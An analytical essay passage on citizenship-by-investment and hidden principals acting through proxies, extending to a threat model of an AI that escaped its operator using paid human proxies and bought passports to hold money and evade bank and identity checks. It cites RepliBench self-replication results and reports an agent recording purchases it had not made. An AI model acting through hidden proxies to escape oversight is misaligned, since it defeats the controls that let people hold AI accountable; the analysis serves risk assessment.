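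This account comes from an undated marketing page on BDO's website. BDO doesn't name the program or the company, or say how many of the applications succeeded. The employees may have wanted second passports for their own reasons, and their employer may simply have helped, so the account doesn't prove that anyone used them as proxies.

It does show how a group can look suspicious when each member looks fine. An investigator with one of those files would have seen an employee with a clean record. BDO noticed the pattern because it had more than 20 files. A program that divides its applications among several firms would have to compare them itself. The JRCC, the regional vetting centre, could do this for all five Caribbean programs. It would be sensible to look for shared employers, addresses and sources of payment.

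In Britain, the hidden party supplied the money but did not want the visa. FATF/OECD describe a husband and wife who helped clients pretend to invest £1 million under the British investor visa. A lending company controlled by the husband supplied the money on condition that it went to a company controlled by his wife, which invested it abroad. The clients paid £200,000 each and never controlled the £1 million. A later scheme simulated a £2 million investment for a fee of £400,000.

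The applicants here wanted to live in Britain themselves, and the organisers wanted their fees. But an official reading one of the files would have faced the same difficulty as with a proxy, because the money was in the applicant's name while someone else controlled it.

### Questions about the money

A well-chosen proxy can truthfully answer most questions about identity. The name, face and fingerprints are real, and the police certificate is clean. The money is much harder to explain because it comes from the principal.

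Someone earning US$40,000 a year would have to save their entire income for five years to afford a US$200,000 donation. An investigator who compares the two figures will want to know who paid. If the proxy admits that the money was a gift or a loan, the program can investigate the person who provided it, as the FATF and OECD recommend when an applicant's money comes from an associate or extended family member. The principal is then no longer hidden, or has to find another person to pose as the donor.

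If the proxy claims to have earned the money, that claim has to match their work history, tax records and bank accounts. The forged contracts in Singapore show that a false claim can go undetected for years if nobody contacts the supposed buyer, employer or bank.

A principal could choose a proxy who is already rich, which would make the donation easy to explain. But a rich proxy would probably want more pay, have more to lose and feel less need to obey.

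In a Turkish case described by FATF/OECD, a man wanted to use an account that had been inactive since 2017 to buy property in Turkey. He told the bank he was visiting as a tourist, but tried to make a payment labelled as a fee for an immigration appointment. The bank reported him to MASAK, Turkey's financial intelligence unit, which found that he was involved in crime and money laundering abroad. The authorities stopped him from applying for citizenship. If he had sent a proxy with no record, MASAK would have had little evidence beyond the unusual payment and whatever it could learn about the source of the money.

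The citizenship program may check the source of the money only once, but a bank should ask about it again, and about the account's beneficial owner, whenever payments don't fit the customer. A hidden principal probably wants the account for payments that the proxy would not normally make. The more of these payments go through the account, the more often the proxy may have to lie to the bank, at some personal legal risk.

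A beneficial owner has to be a human being, so if an AI controlled the money and no person did, the bank would have no correct name to record. The proxy could give their own name as legal owner, but the record would then omit the AI that made the decisions.

Most AI agents today do not create this problem, since a company or person runs them and owns the money they spend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the two full-time workers hired by the AI agent Luna are legally employees of Andon Labs, so a bank or labour inspector can ask the company who is responsible. An AI that had escaped its operator's control, or was spending money its operator did not know about, would be a harder case.

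### What AI agents have done so far

The best evidence on identity checks comes from RepliBench, a set of tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. It measures skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. Some tasks involve the "know your customer" checks that financial firms use to identify new clients, and others involve buying computing power.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 percent.

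That is an average over several kinds of task, so it does not measure how well the models handled identity checks. The tests also simplified real situations, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to manage the whole process outside a laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since summer 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

The models in the 2025 tests were best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and worst at keeping access to the computers they copied themselves to. A citizenship application would require a different kind of persistence, because the AI would have to keep a proxy cooperating through months of processing and for years afterwards.

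An AI acting through a human proxy would not need to fake the proxy's identity, because a real person can attend an interview and give their own fingerprints. As AI gets better at passing online identity checks alone, it will have less need for human proxies to open ordinary accounts. Progress on RepliBench is therefore a poor measure of how useful a bought passport would be to an AI.

The evidence that AI agents pay people is more direct. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after noticing that supplies were low, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. Lichtenberg describes how the Stockholm café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. RentAHuman now claims to have more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

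The number of profiles is a poor measure of how much work AI agents buy. Mehta and Deshkumar found that about a third of the tasks on the site came through software channels instead of the ordinary website. A person could have been using the software, but some accounts posted new tasks about every half minute, which looks automated. At most a few percent of the available places had been filled. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and submitted proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid.

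In the study, the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that came through the software channels. Workers therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was giving the instructions, and could become proxies for an AI without knowing it.

Some of the tasks were close to renting out an identity. A few employers wanted someone to stand in for another person at work, and others wanted people to open accounts or complete a financial platform's identity checks. The workers used documents they already had. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious tasks into six categories, none of which concerns citizenship.

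### One AI with many proxies

AI safety activists have long warned, according to Semafor, that an AI without a body could still be very dangerous if it paid people to act for it. With US$20 million, an AI could also buy citizenship for 100 such proxies at the minimum price. They could open accounts and companies in many countries without needing to know about each other. If the police arrested one or a government revoked a passport, the AI could continue to act through the other 99.

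The plan depends on people who would have good reasons to betray it. Suppose a proxy holds US$1 million for the AI and decides to keep the money. The AI can't sue because the law does not recognise it as a party to the agreement, and having a human sue on its behalf would draw attention to the arrangement. Criminal groups deal with this problem through family ties and threats of violence. An AI could hire people to make threats, but they would be more proxies who might talk.

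Regular pay would be a better way to keep proxies loyal. A proxy who expects to earn US$40,000 every year may not want to steal US$20,000 today. The AI could keep each balance too small to be worth stealing, but then each proxy could do less for it. If it also hid from the proxies that they were working for an AI, they could tell the police less, but they could still take the money or report a strange employer.

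Having many proxies also makes exposure more likely. If each had a 5 percent chance per year of giving the arrangement away, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 40 percent with ten proxies and more than 99 percent with 100.

Discovery of one proxy could expose the others, because their money would come from the same place and all of them would need believable explanations for suddenly having US$200,000. If the proxies had nothing in common, the AI might lose only one account and one passport. A shared, ordinary employer was enough for an investigator to group BDO's applicants. Buying citizenship would also bring the proxies to the attention of professional investigators whom most hired workers never meet.

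Managing so many people is also difficult. In an experiment with about 25 Fortune journalists, an Andon Labs agent called Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Lichtenberg reports that it did well with one task but struggled with many at once. Luna, an AI store manager, wrote an attendance policy for its shop and then forgot it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after Andon Labs stepped in. These weaknesses are probably temporary, and newer models may already have fewer of them, but a proxy will still have the legal right to keep what is in their name.

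The strongest objection is that such an AI would have little reason to buy citizenship. It could spend the US$20 million on employees, lawyers and contractors who already have suitable passports and can open accounts where they live. Most would not need to know anything unusual about their employer. The danger the activists warn of comes from the AI's money and its ability to direct people, and it would exist even if every government stopped selling passports.

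Citizenship might still be useful as payment. A proxy from a poor or repressive country could value a second passport more than its price in cash, especially if it covered their children. But the AI could make that payment only once, and it could not take the passport back if the proxy stopped working for it afterwards.
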